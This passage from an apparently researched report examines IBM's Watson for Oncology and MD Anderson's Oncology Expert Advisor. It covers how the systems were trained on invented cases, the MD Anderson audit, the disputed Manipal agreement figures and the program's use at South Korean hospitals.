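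A few hundred cases is not much for a program with so many attributes. Just 20 attributes with two possible values each would give more than a million combinations. Most of those differences would not affect treatment, so a small, carefully chosen set could still work. But MSK used 106 invented patients for all of ovarian cancer, while Keikes and colleagues used 190 to test a single decision in colon cancer and included only three ages.

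The 2013 prototype used both real and synthetic cases. MSK used real cases in 2014 and later replaced them with synthetic ones. It told STAT that it switched because standards of care changed so quickly that old records did not necessarily reflect the latest standards, and because synthetic cases let doctors include a wider range of treatments than individual MSK patients had received.

The first reason is correct about old treatments. The Beijing researchers entered 165 patients' cases from 2014 to 2018 into a May 2019 version of the program. Only five of the patients had received a treatment that the program graded "recommended," mainly because treatment had changed and China had been slower than the US to approve the new drugs. A program trained on the treatments those patients received would have given outdated advice.

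But this is only an argument against copying old treatment decisions. MSK's doctors could have taken real patient records, removed the treatments and graded the options by current standards. Invented cases become outdated just as quickly, because their grades also reflect the standards at the time a doctor wrote them.

The second and stronger reason is that real records contain many common cases and few rare ones. Keikes and colleagues invented their own patients partly for this reason. But their test could not show how the program would perform on the mix of patients a hospital sees, and training on invented cases has the same weakness. MSK said it had designed its cases to represent groups of its real patients. Jonathan Chen, who studies medical data at Stanford, told STAT he would want to see some validation of that.

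### Grading without evidence

In 2017, STAT reporters watched a training session for bladder cancer in Manhattan. Five IBM engineers met with a surgeon, a radiation oncologist and a specialist in chemotherapy and targeted drugs. Andrew Seidman, one of MSK's lead trainers, led the doctors. Scientific American reprinted STAT's account.

Within minutes, the doctors had to decide what the program should recommend for patients who still had bladder cancer after six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder. Tim Donahue, the surgeon, said that this seldom cured such patients and that in his experience it did not improve their survival. Another was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. "There's a lack of evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, who did not know whether a treatment belonged in green without evidence. The doctors had to grade the options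 anyway, and they moved on to other scenarios. They had plenty of evidence for some, but in many others the best choice was unclear or depended on what the patient wanted.

A doctor in another hospital would later see the same green label on a treatment backed by several large trials and on one that three people had chosen together. Some published descriptions of the program obscured this difference. The Chinese colorectal study defines "recommended" as strongly supported by evidence, and the Beijing study defines it similarly. McNamara and colleagues define it more accurately as MSK's preferred approach.

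Norden's count of one or two trainers may also be too low. Three specialists took part in the session, and STAT put the total at "a couple dozen" for the seven cancers covered at the time, or about three per cancer. Even so, the advice for each cancer depended on very few people. The reporters also wrote that later sessions would use data on real MSK patients, which conflicts with Norden's description of the cases as synthetic. The doctors may have modeled their invented patients on real ones, as MSK's later statement suggests.

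### The articles came after the recommendation

The program searched literature that MSK had partly selected for articles to attach to a treatment. The doctors' training of the program had already determined the recommendation, so the search only had to find articles that supported it, and cancer research is a large enough field that there were usually some to find.

Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Busan, South Korea, told STAT that the program recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread there, and the study the program attached showed that they worked in those patients. MSK's doctors may have had a good reason to recommend the drug more widely, but Kang could not learn it from the program. The oncologists who tested the early version had already asked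 for more information on how it scored and ranked treatments, and in 2014 Zauderer and colleagues said they planned to provide it.

The search was still useful as a reference. Jeng-Fong Chiou, of the Taipei Cancer Center in Taiwan, told STAT that it saved doctors from looking up survival rates and other results for each treatment. A doctor who already had several treatments in mind could use the articles to compare them. But an article about different patients, like the one Kang received, could make a doubtful recommendation look better supported than it was.

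### MSK's preferences and the NCCN guidelines

Because the program learned from MSK's doctors, it could recommend treatments that differed from the NCCN guidelines. Norden wrote in July 2017 that MSK's recommendations did differ from them and sometimes reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence." By contrast, the partners reported in their 2013 abstract that all the prototype's treatment plans followed guidelines, and Wu and colleagues name the NCCN guidelines and MSK's expertise in their review as the program's two main sources.

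Keikes and colleagues ran the best outside test of this by comparing the program's advice for their 190 invented colon cancer patients with American (NCCN) and Dutch guidelines. They gave a case a red flag when the program recommended chemotherapy that a guideline ruled out, and an orange flag when it offered such chemotherapy for consideration. Under the Dutch guidelines, 36 percent of cases received a red flag and another 51 percent an orange one, while no case received either flag under the NCCN guidelines.

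The program and the NCCN guidelines still did not agree fully. The researchers also scored how closely the two matched on each patient's treatment options, from −12 to +12. The scores ranged from −4 to +12, with a median of +5. Since there were no flags, the low scores must have come from milder disagreements, such as leaving out a treatment that the guidelines recommended. The researchers had chosen this decision partly because the Dutch guidelines on it were clear, so Norden's criticism may apply mainly to other cancers or to later stages of treatment, where guidelines leave more room for opinion.

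McNamara and colleagues found slight evidence of MSK's influence in their New Jersey study. One of their three breast cancer specialists had worked at MSK five years earlier. She chose the program's "recommended" treatment in 84 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the other specialists. With so few doctors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A departure from the guidelines can be sound, since a leading hospital may adopt a better treatment before a committee does. But a doctor who saw only a green label could not tell whether it reflected a national standard or MSK's preference. Some of those preferences also depended on American drug supplies and insurance, which caused problems in other countries, including South Korea.

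### Keeping up with new treatments

People had to update the program, although the early plan for reading the literature had seemed to imply that it would keep itself up to date. "It's been a struggle to update, I'll be honest," Kris told STAT in 2017. When a new trial changed the standard treatment, the team had to add the new literature and then new cases. A doctor could learn of the change at a conference and prescribe differently the next day, but the program would give the old advice until the team had finished.

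Both the Beijing study and the Chinese colorectal study report that MSK's team updated the program every one to two months. That seems frequent enough even for lung cancer, for which the NCCN revised its main guidelines five times between January and September 2019. Important changes did reach the program, which by May of that year was recommending newer immunotherapy drugs as the first treatment for metastatic lung cancer. But the schedule does not show how long each change took, and Norden had told colleagues in 2017 that the program was slow to adapt to new research and guidelines. By then, training it in seven cancers and keeping it current had taken almost six years, and each additional cancer gave the team more cases to maintain.

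### Experience without outcomes

The 2012 plan was for a system that used outcomes, but the training did not teach the program which patients lived longer or had fewer side effects, because invented patients have no outcomes to learn from. If a treatment in the orange group worked better than the green one, the program would keep recommending the green one until a doctor at MSK changed the grade, no matter how many patients it had processed.

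The program could still correct its trainers in a limited way. "Watson got that one right and we got it wrong," one of them said of some cases, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation*. Without data on patient outcomes, "right" could only mean that the doctors changed their minds after seeing the program's answer. Software can apply its trainers' rules more consistently than they do, but it cannot show that the rules are wrong. In September 2017, when hospitals on five continents already had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, Seidman estimated that the system and its team were past eighth grade but not yet in high school, according to Targeted Oncology's *IBM's Watson a Potentially Valuable Partner for Oncologists*.

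Seidman defended MSK's influence. "We are not at all hesitant about inserting our bias," he told STAT, calling it "a very unapologetic bias." He said the trainers followed the evidence where it existed and gave their own recommendations where it did not, arguing that vast experience was the next best thing to randomized trials. In his view, doctors who rarely saw a particular cancer should not be "handicapped" when MSK could share what it had learned from thousands of patients.

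Seidman makes a good case for relying on experience where no trial exists. A patient whose bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy still needs a treatment, and a specialist who has seen many such patients will probably choose better than a general oncologist who has seen two. But experience is a weaker guide than Seidman suggests, because it is as open to confounding as a comparison of old records. MSK's patients were also generally affluent, and treatments that suited them might not suit poorer patients elsewhere. In addition, the program contained the judgment of a few MSK doctors rather than data on their patients' outcomes.

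Norden suggested two ways to improve the program in his 2017 slides. The first was to add more cases, with a statistician setting the minimum number, so that the program reflected MSK's practice more fully. The second was to start from standard guidelines, adapt them to each country and label the places where MSK did something different. This second approach would have kept what Seidman wanted to share while showing doctors which advice was MSK's opinion. IBM told STAT in July 2018 that it had added national guidelines for several cancers over the previous year, but STAT could not determine whether the company had adopted either of Norden's proposals.

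## MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor, 2012 to 2016

In June 2012, three months after MSK announced its work with IBM, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed a contract for the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system separate from Watson for Oncology. It used the same underlying IBM technology, but different doctors trained it and no other hospital bought it. IBM stressed the separation after the project failed, according to STAT, as quoted by Best Practice AI, a website that collects case studies. The failure is therefore better evidence about the task of reading a patient's whole medical record, which Watson for Oncology mostly left to people, and only indirect evidence about the advice Watson for Oncology gave.

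### The October 2013 announcement

On October 18, 2013, MD Anderson and IBM announced that the hospital was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer." MD Anderson Cancer Center's *MD Anderson Taps IBM Watson to Power "Moon Shots" Mission* (2013) described the system as part of Moon Shots, a program the hospital had started a year earlier to cut deaths from eight cancers. The Oncology Expert Advisor would begin with leukemia. It would build a profile from the notes and test results in a patient's record, compare the profile with published research and guidelines, and offer treatment options. It would also look for clinical trials the patient could join.

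Lynda Chin, who led the project and chaired the hospital's department of genomic medicine, said the system was unusual because it would automatically match patients to clinical trials. The matching was needed, she said, because what doctors already knew "will not be enough for many patients." The hospital had been trying Watson for a little under a year with leukemia doctors who ran trials of new drugs, according to Forbes' *IBM's Watson Now Tackles Clinical Trials At MD Anderson Cancer Center*.

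The partners also expected the system to compare groups of patients, identify those who had responded differently to a treatment and suggest reasons for the difference. Watson for Oncology could not have done this after MSK began training it on invented patients. In October 2013, though, the MD Anderson system was only a prototype, and the partners described most of its uses as what it was "expected" to do.

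### From one leukemia to lung cancer

The project started with the myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of diseases in which the bone marrow makes faulty blood cells and which can turn into leukemia. Eight months later the hospital asked to add five types of leukemia. According to the University of Texas System Board of Regents' *Consent Agenda* (2013), the expansion raised the cost of the work above $2.5 million, and the IBM contract was capped at $16.4 million, which the hospital would pay from patient income and donations. If the system went into full operation, IBM would receive about a third of the value the hospital got from it, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, unless the hospital chose to run the service itself.

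Live testing of the leukemia version began on October 1, 2013, less than three weeks before the announcement. By February 2014 the hospital was telling the regents, who govern its university system, that the project had "proven the feasibility of the tool." The hospital thought the remaining question was whether doctors outside a specialist center would use the tool. It asked for up to $15 million in donated money to hire a firm that would test the system at other providers, such as Banner Health in Phoenix, according to the University of Texas System Board of Regents' *Health Affairs Committee* (2014).

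Those tests never took place. They were planned as pilots at two other hospitals, according to a Forbes article quoted by Best Practice AI. Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* reports that Chin gave the university's auditors two reasons. Partners lacked interest, and compliance and security reviews of the online store that would hold patients' data took time. Dinsmore, a critic of the project, thinks these reasons contradict each other, because a hospital with no interest would never reach a security review. Both could be true, though, if different hospitals dropped out for different reasons or if one lost interest while it waited. Dinsmore guesses that hospitals refused to upload patients' records, but he offers no evidence.

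The project expanded to another disease rather than to other hospitals. The team added lung cancer about two years after the leukemia expansion, according to the IT magazine CIO. The hospital and IBM extended their contract 12 times in all. The consulting firm PwC, which the hospital had hired alongside IBM, also took on more work connecting the system to clinical and research databases. Lung cancer has its own drugs, trials and tests, so the system needed a lot of new training, although doctors were not yet using the leukemia version in ordinary care.

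### Reading the notes

Some of the hospital's doctors were impressed by Watson's summaries of patients' histories. Koichi Takahashi, a leukemia specialist, told the Washington Post in June 2015 that Watson's ability to produce them was "amazing," and added, "He beats me." His colleague Candida Vitale said that nobody could put so much information together even by working all night. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes both doctors. Such summaries save a doctor time even when they contain a few mistakes that the doctor can catch, but software that chooses treatments from its own summaries needs to be more accurate.

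Chin told STAT shortly before leaving the university that messy medical records had been one of three obstacles. For example, a note might read "tolerated second cycle, holding drug until counts recover." A doctor would understand that the patient has had two rounds of treatment and that the pause is temporary. Software has to find the drug's name and start date in other documents, and must not record the pause as a failed treatment. These details matter because the next treatment for leukemia often depends on which drugs the patient has already had and how well they worked.

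The team published two sets of accuracy results. Takahashi and colleagues tested the leukemia version on past patients, treating the decisions of the hospital's specialists as the right answers, and reported the results in *MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor powered by IBM Watson*, an abstract for the 2014 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. The system's recommendations of standard treatments were correct 82.6 percent of the time. It suggested a wrong treatment with high confidence in 2.9 percent of cases. These errors are more dangerous than low-confidence ones because a doctor has less reason to question them.

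Simon, DiNardo and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, published in The Oncologist in 2019. They tested the system on old records, using correct answers they had established for about 1,000 patients. They reported recall, the share of correct items that the system found, and precision, the share of its answers that were correct. To measure how well it read records, they combined the two in an F1 score, which is high only if both are high.

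| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Extracting facts that do not depend on time, such as the diagnosis | F1 score of 90 to 96% |
| Extracting facts that depend on time, such as the sequence of past treatments | F1 score of 63 to 65% |
| Suggesting approved treatments | Recall 99.9%, precision 88% |
| Finding suitable clinical trials | Recall 97.9%, precision 96.9% |

The trial matching that Chin had promised worked well in this test. The system also rarely missed a suitable approved treatment, though about one in eight of its suggestions was wrong. After years of work on one hospital's records, it could reliably identify a patient's disease, but it scored only in the low sixties on treatment history, which it often got wrong or left incomplete.

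The developers ran both tests on past patients at the hospital whose doctors had trained the system. Like the agreement studies on Watson for Oncology, the tests did not measure any effect on decisions or patients.

Chin's second obstacle was putting such a system into practice: how to test its safety, satisfy regulators and fit it into a doctor's day. The third was a shortage of data. Even a system that made competent recommendations would need records from many patients at many hospitals before it could find anything that improved on existing care. Dinsmore replies that the team should never have begun, because it knew from the start that it had only one hospital's data. But the 2014 plan was to get more by having hospitals in MD Anderson's network use the system, which would collect data on their patients' treatments, responses and side effects. When the outside pilots fell through, the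 project lost that source of data as well as its first outside users.

Dinsmore also doubts that messy records can explain the failure. He argues that a team that had found them unmanageable would not have asked to add five more leukemias, and he dates that request to 18 months after the work began. The team made the request after eight months, before live testing had started. It may not yet have known how hard the records would be to work with.

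### The change of records system

In 2016, MD Anderson replaced its electronic records system, ClinicStation, with one made by Epic. The internal pilots for leukemia and lung cancer had run on ClinicStation, and the auditors wrote that the Oncology Expert Advisor "has not been updated to integrate with the current system." Cancer specialists at the hospital told the auditors that testing could not resume until the Advisor was integrated with the Epic system and its drug and clinical trial information were updated, according to the technology news site Ars Technica.

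*IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* suggests that the switch to Epic may have ended the project. The auditors recorded that the system was not connected to Epic, but did not suggest that the switch ended the project. The missing connection explains why the system could not be tested in late 2016, but not why nobody had built the connection or paid for it.

The hospital had known for years that it would replace ClinicStation, so the team had about three years to prepare. The 2013 agenda of the University of Texas System Board of Regents includes a deal worth up to $80 million for staff to support ClinicStation while the hospital looked for a commercial replacement. The next item is the IBM contract, a request to spend more on software that read ClinicStation's records.

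### The audit

The University of Texas System finished its special review of the project on January 31, 2017. The review covered how the hospital bought goods and services, according to its full title as given in Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The hospital had spent $62.1 million, of which about $39 million went to IBM and nearly $23 million to PwC. IBM stopped supporting the system on September 1, 2016. As of that month, no doctor was using it in clinical care and no other hospital had tried it. Under the agreement then in force, the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use," and doctors could not use it to treat patients except as needed to test and evaluate it.

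Most of the auditors' criticism concerned how the hospital bought services. Of seven service agreements, it had put only one, worth $18.75 million, out to competitive bidding, according to *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold* (Dworetzky, 2017). The other six totaled $51.4 million. The hospital had not formally justified two of those as exceptions to competitive bidding, and someone without the authority had approved a contract change. Some fees were just below the amount that required the regents' approval. The hospital paid invoices whether or not the contractors had delivered the work, and it spent donations it had not yet received, leaving the project with an $11.59 million deficit.

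The regents approved the IBM contract, capped at $16.4 million, in February 2013, and the request for up to $15 million came before them a year later. Together these amount to about half of the total, so CIO overstates the case when it reports that the hospital spent almost all the money without the board's approval. The University of Texas System's *Annual Audit Report Fiscal Year 2017* (2017) is milder, concluding that MD Anderson's purchasing procedures were sufficient but that the hospital had not applied them consistently to this project.

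The auditors did not assess the technology, so their audit does not prove that Watson gave bad cancer advice. *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017) reports that they warned readers not to take their results as a judgment on the system's "scientific basis or functional capabilities." An outside consultant was reviewing those questions separately.

### The replies

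Chin had kept the project outside the hospital's normal IT approval process on the grounds that it was research. The auditors thought the IT department should have overseen it, though they found the hospital's rules ambiguous. The Cancer Letter's *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (2017) treated the classification of AI projects in general as an open question. Chin replied to the auditors that the IT leadership had never asked her to follow its policies and had therefore silently agreed with her. She also accused the auditors of dismissing her expert opinion, which she said "calls into question the objectivity of your findings."

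She could reasonably argue that the work was research, since nobody knew in 2012 whether software could do what she wanted. But research software that reads live hospital records also depends on the people who run the records system. They knew the system was going to be replaced and could have planned for it with her team.

William McRaven, the chancellor of the university system, defended the changes of direction. He wrote that the goals had shifted because the work was research, which often made the tasks in the original contracts irrelevant. He conceded that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised targets. A research project can change its goals for good reasons, but the hospital still needed to record the new goals before paying for the work.

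IBM correctly pointed out that the auditors had reviewed purchasing, not the value of the system. It then cited the audit as support for the system, saying the state had found that Watson "achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer decision support." The auditors had only repeated what the hospital's cancer specialists told them about an internal pilot, along with the specialists' warning that the system needed significant updating before further tests. IBM also described the figure as agreement with experts. The figure is unrelated to the 90 percent that WellPoint's Samuel Nussbaum had claimed in 2013 for the system trained at MSK.

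IBM told Forbes that the project had succeeded and that doctors could probably have started using the system if MD Anderson had wanted to continue. This is hard to reconcile with IBM's agreement with the hospital, which described the system as not ready for clinical use. MD Anderson said that it had put the project on hold when appropriate and would seek competitive bids, with IBM free to bid again, to see how far the industry had progressed.

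### How much was Watson's fault

Bad management explains much of the waste. Better managers would have limited the system to one disease until it worked, tied payments to written targets and planned for the new records system in 2013. They might have produced a leukemia tool that one hospital used, or at least have learned sooner and for less money that they could not build one. Dinsmore blames the failure on poor leadership, and the evidence on spending and planning supports him.

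The purchasing violations less convincingly explain the whole failure. They cost money and damaged trust, but they did not make the software misread patients' treatment histories. The team's own figures show that it often did so, even with the hospital's own records. IBM and MD Anderson had announced a system that would read messy records and learn from them, but four years of work by IBM's engineers and some of the world's leading leukemia specialists did not produce one that was ready for patients. A better-run project would have faced the same problem, and would have faced it again at every hospital that kept its records differently.

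MSK and IBM had encountered similar problems with free-text notes, and Watson for Oncology reached the market partly because it left clinicians to read most of them.

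## Manipal Hospitals in India and the 93 percent agreement figure

At Manipal's cancer center in Bengaluru, oncologists read the patients' records themselves and entered the details into Watson for Oncology, so the program did not have to read the records, a task at which MD Anderson's system had failed. Somashekhar and colleagues reported in 2018 that the program's advice for 638 breast cancers matched the decisions of the hospital's tumor board in 93 percent of cases. That is near the top of the range in the 26 Watson studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, where agreement ranged from 23 to 96 percent.

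### How the researchers made the comparison

S. P. Somashekhar, the surgeon who chaired the cancer center, presented the first results in San Antonio in December 2016. Hagen reported in *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test* (2016) that Manipal had been using Watson for six months by then. The tumor board had chosen treatments for the 638 patients between 2014 and 2016, and Watson produced its recommendations for all of them in 2016.

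The people who entered the data did not know what the board had discussed, according to Healio's *IBM Watson for Oncology platform highly concordant with physician recommendations* (2016). The program considered more than 100 facts about each patient, some of which called for judgment, so someone who knew the board's choice might have leaned toward entries that would produce it.

Coiera, who reviewed the full paper, says that two senior oncology fellows entered the data. He points out that nobody measured whether they would have entered the same patient in the same way. The fellows also did much of the hard work by finding the relevant facts in each record, so they deserve some of the credit for the agreement. The researchers left out colloid, adenocystic, tubular and secretory breast cancers, which the program did not cover. These types are rare, so leaving them out probably changed the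 result very little.

Three of the paper's eleven authors, including Andrew Norden, worked for IBM's Watson Health division. A fourth, Martín-J. Sepúlveda, had retired from IBM Research. Six worked at Manipal, an IBM customer with its own reasons to hope the program was good. The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016* reports that the study had no external funding and that Somashekhar declared no conflicts of interest, while acknowledging IBM Watson Health as a collaborator. The paper includes the less flattering figures along with the 93 percent, but people with a stake in the result chose how to calculate it, and one of their choices raised the figure by 20 percentage points.

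### From 73 to 93 percent

The researchers compared the program with the board twice. Agreement with the board's original decisions was 73 percent. The researchers then sent the cases that did not match back to the board, which decided on them again in 2016, and agreement rose to 93 percent. In both comparisons, a case counted as a match if the program had graded the board's choice either "recommended" or "for consideration."

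| Grade of the board's choice | Original decisions | After the board reconsidered the mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 46%, about 293 patients | 62%, about 396 patients |
| For consideration | 27%, about 172 patients | 31%, about 198 patients |
| No match | 27%, about 172 patients | 7%, about 45 patients |

It made sense to ask the board again because its earlier decisions could have been out of date. Suppose it chose the standard drug for a patient in 2014, and trials published in 2015 showed a newer drug to be better. In 2016 the program would recommend the newer drug, and the board might too if it saw the same patient that year. The first comparison would count this as a disagreement, although the only difference was the date.

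Coiera objects that the board reconsidered only the mismatches, so agreement could rise or stay the same but not fall. He therefore considers 73 percent the only trustworthy figure. He also stresses the 46 percent, because the paper does not report how many treatments the program typically listed "for consideration," and a long list is easy to match.

The bias he describes could be large or small. If the board had also reconsidered the roughly 466 patients who matched at first, and had moved one in ten of them to a treatment outside the program's green and orange lists, final agreement would have been about 86 percent. The same doctors may also give different answers when asked twice about a difficult patient, even with no new evidence. When they reconsider only the mismatches, such changes can only raise the agreement figure.

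The table contains some evidence in the program's favor, however. About 127 patients moved from a mismatch to a match, and about four in five of them were in the "recommended" group, compared with only 63 percent of the original matches. If the board had merely been inconsistent, its new choices should have been split between the two grades much as before. The shift toward "recommended" suggests that many of the original decisions had become outdated and that the board, deciding again in 2016, chose the current standard treatment. If so, the rate at which the program and the board would agree on the same day lies between Coiera's 73 percent and 93 percent.

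The authors describe the second review as blinded, which presumably means that the board did not see the program's advice. Hagen reports that the board changed its decision in 63 percent of the mismatched cases, and that the authors said Watson's recommendations often led the board to reconsider. If the board was blinded, the program only determined which cases went back for review, so the changes are not evidence that its advice persuaded anyone.

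IBM published both the 73 percent and the 90 percent that the team had reached by December 2016. Norden wrote that the rise showed Watson had "stayed up-to-speed with the science." Much of the press gave only the higher number. *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* (Monegain, 2016) included the 73 percent but attributed it to "a separate, retrospective analysis," although it came from the first half of the same study.

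### Metastatic disease and older patients

At the San Antonio meeting, Somashekhar also reported that agreement was 79 percent for the 514 patients without metastatic disease and 46 percent for the 124 with it. Most reports printed these figures directly below the 90 percent, although no average of 79 and 46 can equal 90. According to The Hospitalist, the mismatch arose because the figures for the two groups used the board's original decisions. Weighted by the number of patients, those figures average 73 percent.

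The figures for tumor type caused more confusion. Several reports put agreement at 68 percent for triple-negative cancers, which lack HER2 and both hormone receptors, and at 35 percent for "HER2-negative" cancers, apparently meaning those that lack HER2 but have hormone receptors. This second type usually makes up more than half of all breast cancers. But if agreement on it had been only 35 percent, it could have accounted for at most about 40 percent of Manipal's patients, even if the program had matched the board on everyone else. The Hospitalist applies the 35 percent only to metastatic HER2-negative disease, which is far more plausible. The 68 percent is probably for metastatic patients too, because it is below the average for all patients, yet The Hospitalist calls triple-negative disease the program's best group. Somashekhar attributed the gap between the two types to triple-negative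 cancers having fewer treatments available.

By 2018 overall agreement had risen from 90 to 93 percent, a difference of about 19 patients. Agreement in the first comparison was still 73 percent, so the extra matches came from the second review. The authors now reported that receptor status alone did not affect agreement. This could be consistent with the 2016 figures if those covered only metastatic patients and the board's original decisions. Agreement was still lower in stages I and IV than in stages II and III.

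Agreement also fell with age. Compared with patients under 45, it was significantly lower in every older group except those aged 55 to 64. Coiera suggests that the board may have allowed for older patients' other illnesses and the possibility that aggressive treatment makes little sense for them in ways the program did not. He advises caution about all these differences because the study was not designed to test them and included few stage I patients.

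In metastatic disease, the doctors seem to have departed from Watson's recommendations in the opposite direction. Somashekhar said that Watson tended to make conservative recommendations based on the best available evidence, while the doctors were more likely to choose aggressive chemotherapy in the hope of a strong response. Norden attributed the differences to doctors adapting sound advice to the patient's circumstances. Hagen notes that the study was not designed to find out why the recommendations differed, so its results cannot settle which explanation is right. If Somashekhar is right, some of the disagreements were about which treatment was medically better, and either Watson or the doctors may have been recommending worse treatment.

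Because agreement differed by stage, the headline figure also depends on which patients a hospital sees. If half of Manipal's patients had had metastatic disease, agreement with its doctors' original decisions would have been about 62 percent instead of 73.

### Simpler programs did as well

Wu and colleagues list several older or simpler programs that agreed with tumor boards on breast cancer about as often as Watson did. OncoDoc2, a French decision tree based on guidelines, matched the board exactly in 91.7 percent of 1,624 cases. A British program called MATE agreed with the board in 93.2 percent of 1,056 cases. Oncoguide, a Dutch set of decision trees, matched exactly in 85 percent of 118 breast cancer cases and at least partly in 94 percent.

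These studies used different rules for a match, and a board that follows national guidelines will tend to agree with a program built from those guidelines. Still, doctors can read a decision tree and see why it gives an answer, which they could not do with Watson. In HealthyWomen's *Could a Computer Help Guide Breast Cancer Treatments?* (2016), Harold Burstein, an oncologist at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, said the Manipal study suggested that Watson could validate good decisions, but that such decisions were "already based on detailed treatment algorithms that are available worldwide."

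### What the hospital hoped to gain

Manipal's main argument for the program was its speed. Doctors took an average of 20 minutes per case, and about 12 minutes once they knew the cases better. Watson took a median of 40 seconds. At these rates, all 638 patients would take doctors about 128 hours at their faster pace and Watson about 7 hours.

Comparing the 20 minutes with Watson's 40 seconds is not quite fair to the doctors. Healio describes the 20 minutes as the time the board took to reach a recommendation, but The ASCO Post describes it as the time taken to capture and analyze the data by hand. The 40 seconds can hardly include the work of the fellows, who had to read each record and enter the facts. A 40-second answer also doesn't save the board any time if the board still discusses the patient.

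The time matters more for patients the board never discusses. According to IBM, the board reviewed the most complex cases each week, so some simpler ones presumably never reached it. If the 12 minutes were the whole board's time, each discussion took about two and a half to three hours of specialists' work, because 12 to 15 of them attended, and no hospital could easily give that to every patient. A program that usually listed the board's choice among its options could give a doctor working alone some of the benefit of a board meeting. Stephanie Bernik, a cancer surgeon at Lenox Hill Hospital in New York, told HealthyWomen that it was "almost like getting a second opinion" and probably very good for physicians who did not work in a group.

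This is probably the best case for Watson for Oncology, and it does not depend on the program being better than experts. But a patient whose case the board does not discuss would otherwise rely on a single oncologist's judgment, and the study did not measure how often single oncologists at Manipal agreed with the board. The program had little to add if they already agreed in nine cases out of ten, but it might have helped a great deal if they agreed in only six and could pick the right treatment from its list. Even after the second review, the board's choice was in the green group for only 62 percent of patients, so a doctor who took any green option would often have chosen a different treatment from the board.

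Somashekhar and colleagues concluded that the program might be especially helpful in centers with few breast cancer experts. Coiera replied that the study does not support this, because it has no data on how the advice affects doctors' decisions or how changed decisions affect patients. Somashekhar had been careful about this earlier, saying in San Antonio, "We did not determine superiority or inferiority."

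### The 2019 follow-up

Manipal's doctors later collected some of the missing data on decisions and reported it in a 2019 cancer conference abstract by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*. Between 2016 and 2018, the board decided on treatment for 1,000 patients with breast, lung, colon or rectal cancer. For each patient, it then saw Watson's advice and the attached evidence, and could change its decision. This removed the timing problem, because the board's decision and Watson's advice dated from the same point.

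The board changed its decision for 136 patients, or 13.6 percent, which suggests that it took the program's advice seriously. It cited recent evidence for a newer treatment in 55 percent of these cases, a better personalized alternative in 30 percent, and new insights from patient data and clinical experience in 15 percent.

Agreement was 92 percent, almost the same as in the breast cancer study, but it is unclear whether this was measured before or after the board changed some of its decisions. If it was before, the board disagreed with the program on only 80 patients, so at least 56 of the changes must have been to decisions that already matched the program's. If it was after, the original agreement may have been as low as 78 percent. The rates for the individual cancers (92 percent for breast, 93 for rectal, 89 for lung and 81 for colon) average to about 90 percent, not 92. In 2017 IBM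 published the same figures for colon and rectal cancer at Manipal, but 96 percent for lung, so the two sets of results may share some patients.

The authors call the 13.6 percent an "incremental advantage," which assumes that every change was an improvement, but they did not report patient outcomes. They also had no comparison group in which the board took a second look without Watson's help. Such a group would have been useful because, in Manipal's earlier study, the board changed most of its mismatched decisions when it reconsidered them, apparently without seeing the program's advice. Those decisions were up to two years old, so a second look on the same day would have changed fewer, but probably still some.

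## Gachon Gil Medical Center and other South Korean hospitals

Unlike Manipal, where the tumor board saw Watson for Oncology's advice, Gachon University Gil Medical Center in Incheon, near Seoul, also showed it to patients. In September 2016, Gil became the first South Korean hospital to use the program, starting with breast, lung, colon, rectal and stomach cancer. It had 1,400 beds, and its oncologists cared for 50,000 cancer patients a year, according to NS Medical Devices.

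### Why regional hospitals bought it

A hospital of that size had its own cancer specialists. Pusan National University Hospital, which presumably had them too, was about as large and had adopted the program by early 2017, according to Korea Biomedical Review's *Hospital introduces oncology, genomics for 1st time in Korea* (2017). But most Korean cancer patients preferred the big hospitals in Seoul. Gil, Pusan and four other regional hospitals that used Watson formed an "AI Healthcare Consortium" to compete with the Seoul hospitals, Korea Biomedical Review reported.

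Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson program at Gil and chaired the consortium, argued that AI would deepen trust between patients and regional hospitals, so more patients would stay near home. He said this would ease overcrowding in Seoul and reduce excessive medical spending. He acknowledged that some critics accused the hospitals of trying to do business with cancer patients. The program could achieve Lee's goals without changing any treatment, as long as patients believed that a plan made in Incheon or Busan was as good as one made in Seoul.

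The consortium also planned to press for a new insurance payment for AI-based treatment. Song Seok-young of Daegu Catholic University Medical Center said its members would seek recognition for Watson as a new medical technology. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Oncology Clinical Decision Support System for Multidisciplinary Teams* (Lee and Lee, 2020) reports that Korean regulators had classified Watson as software that helps medical staff organize or find information, not as a medical device. This helps explain why IBM could sell it in Korea without a clinical trial. The regulators' description suits the attached articles better than the colored grades, which ranked treatments for a particular patient.

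### Five doctors, a patient and a screen

In Gil's "Watson center," the patient sat with five doctors and a flat-screen television showing the program's output, according to Scientific American. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The tumor board entered the patient's details and ranked the possible chemotherapy treatments, and the program ranked them separately. The board made the final decision, then explained both rankings and the reasons for its choice to the patient.

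Patients also received a packet with the program's treatment options and related articles. Before, doctors had only explained the options aloud. Lee considered the packets one of the most important changes, because patients could do their own research and even disagree with the doctor.

He also said the screen weakened the hierarchy among the doctors. The senior doctor's opinion had traditionally prevailed, but a junior colleague could now point to a survival rate shown beside a recommended treatment. Lee thought it would be humiliating for a senior doctor to keep pushing for a different treatment.

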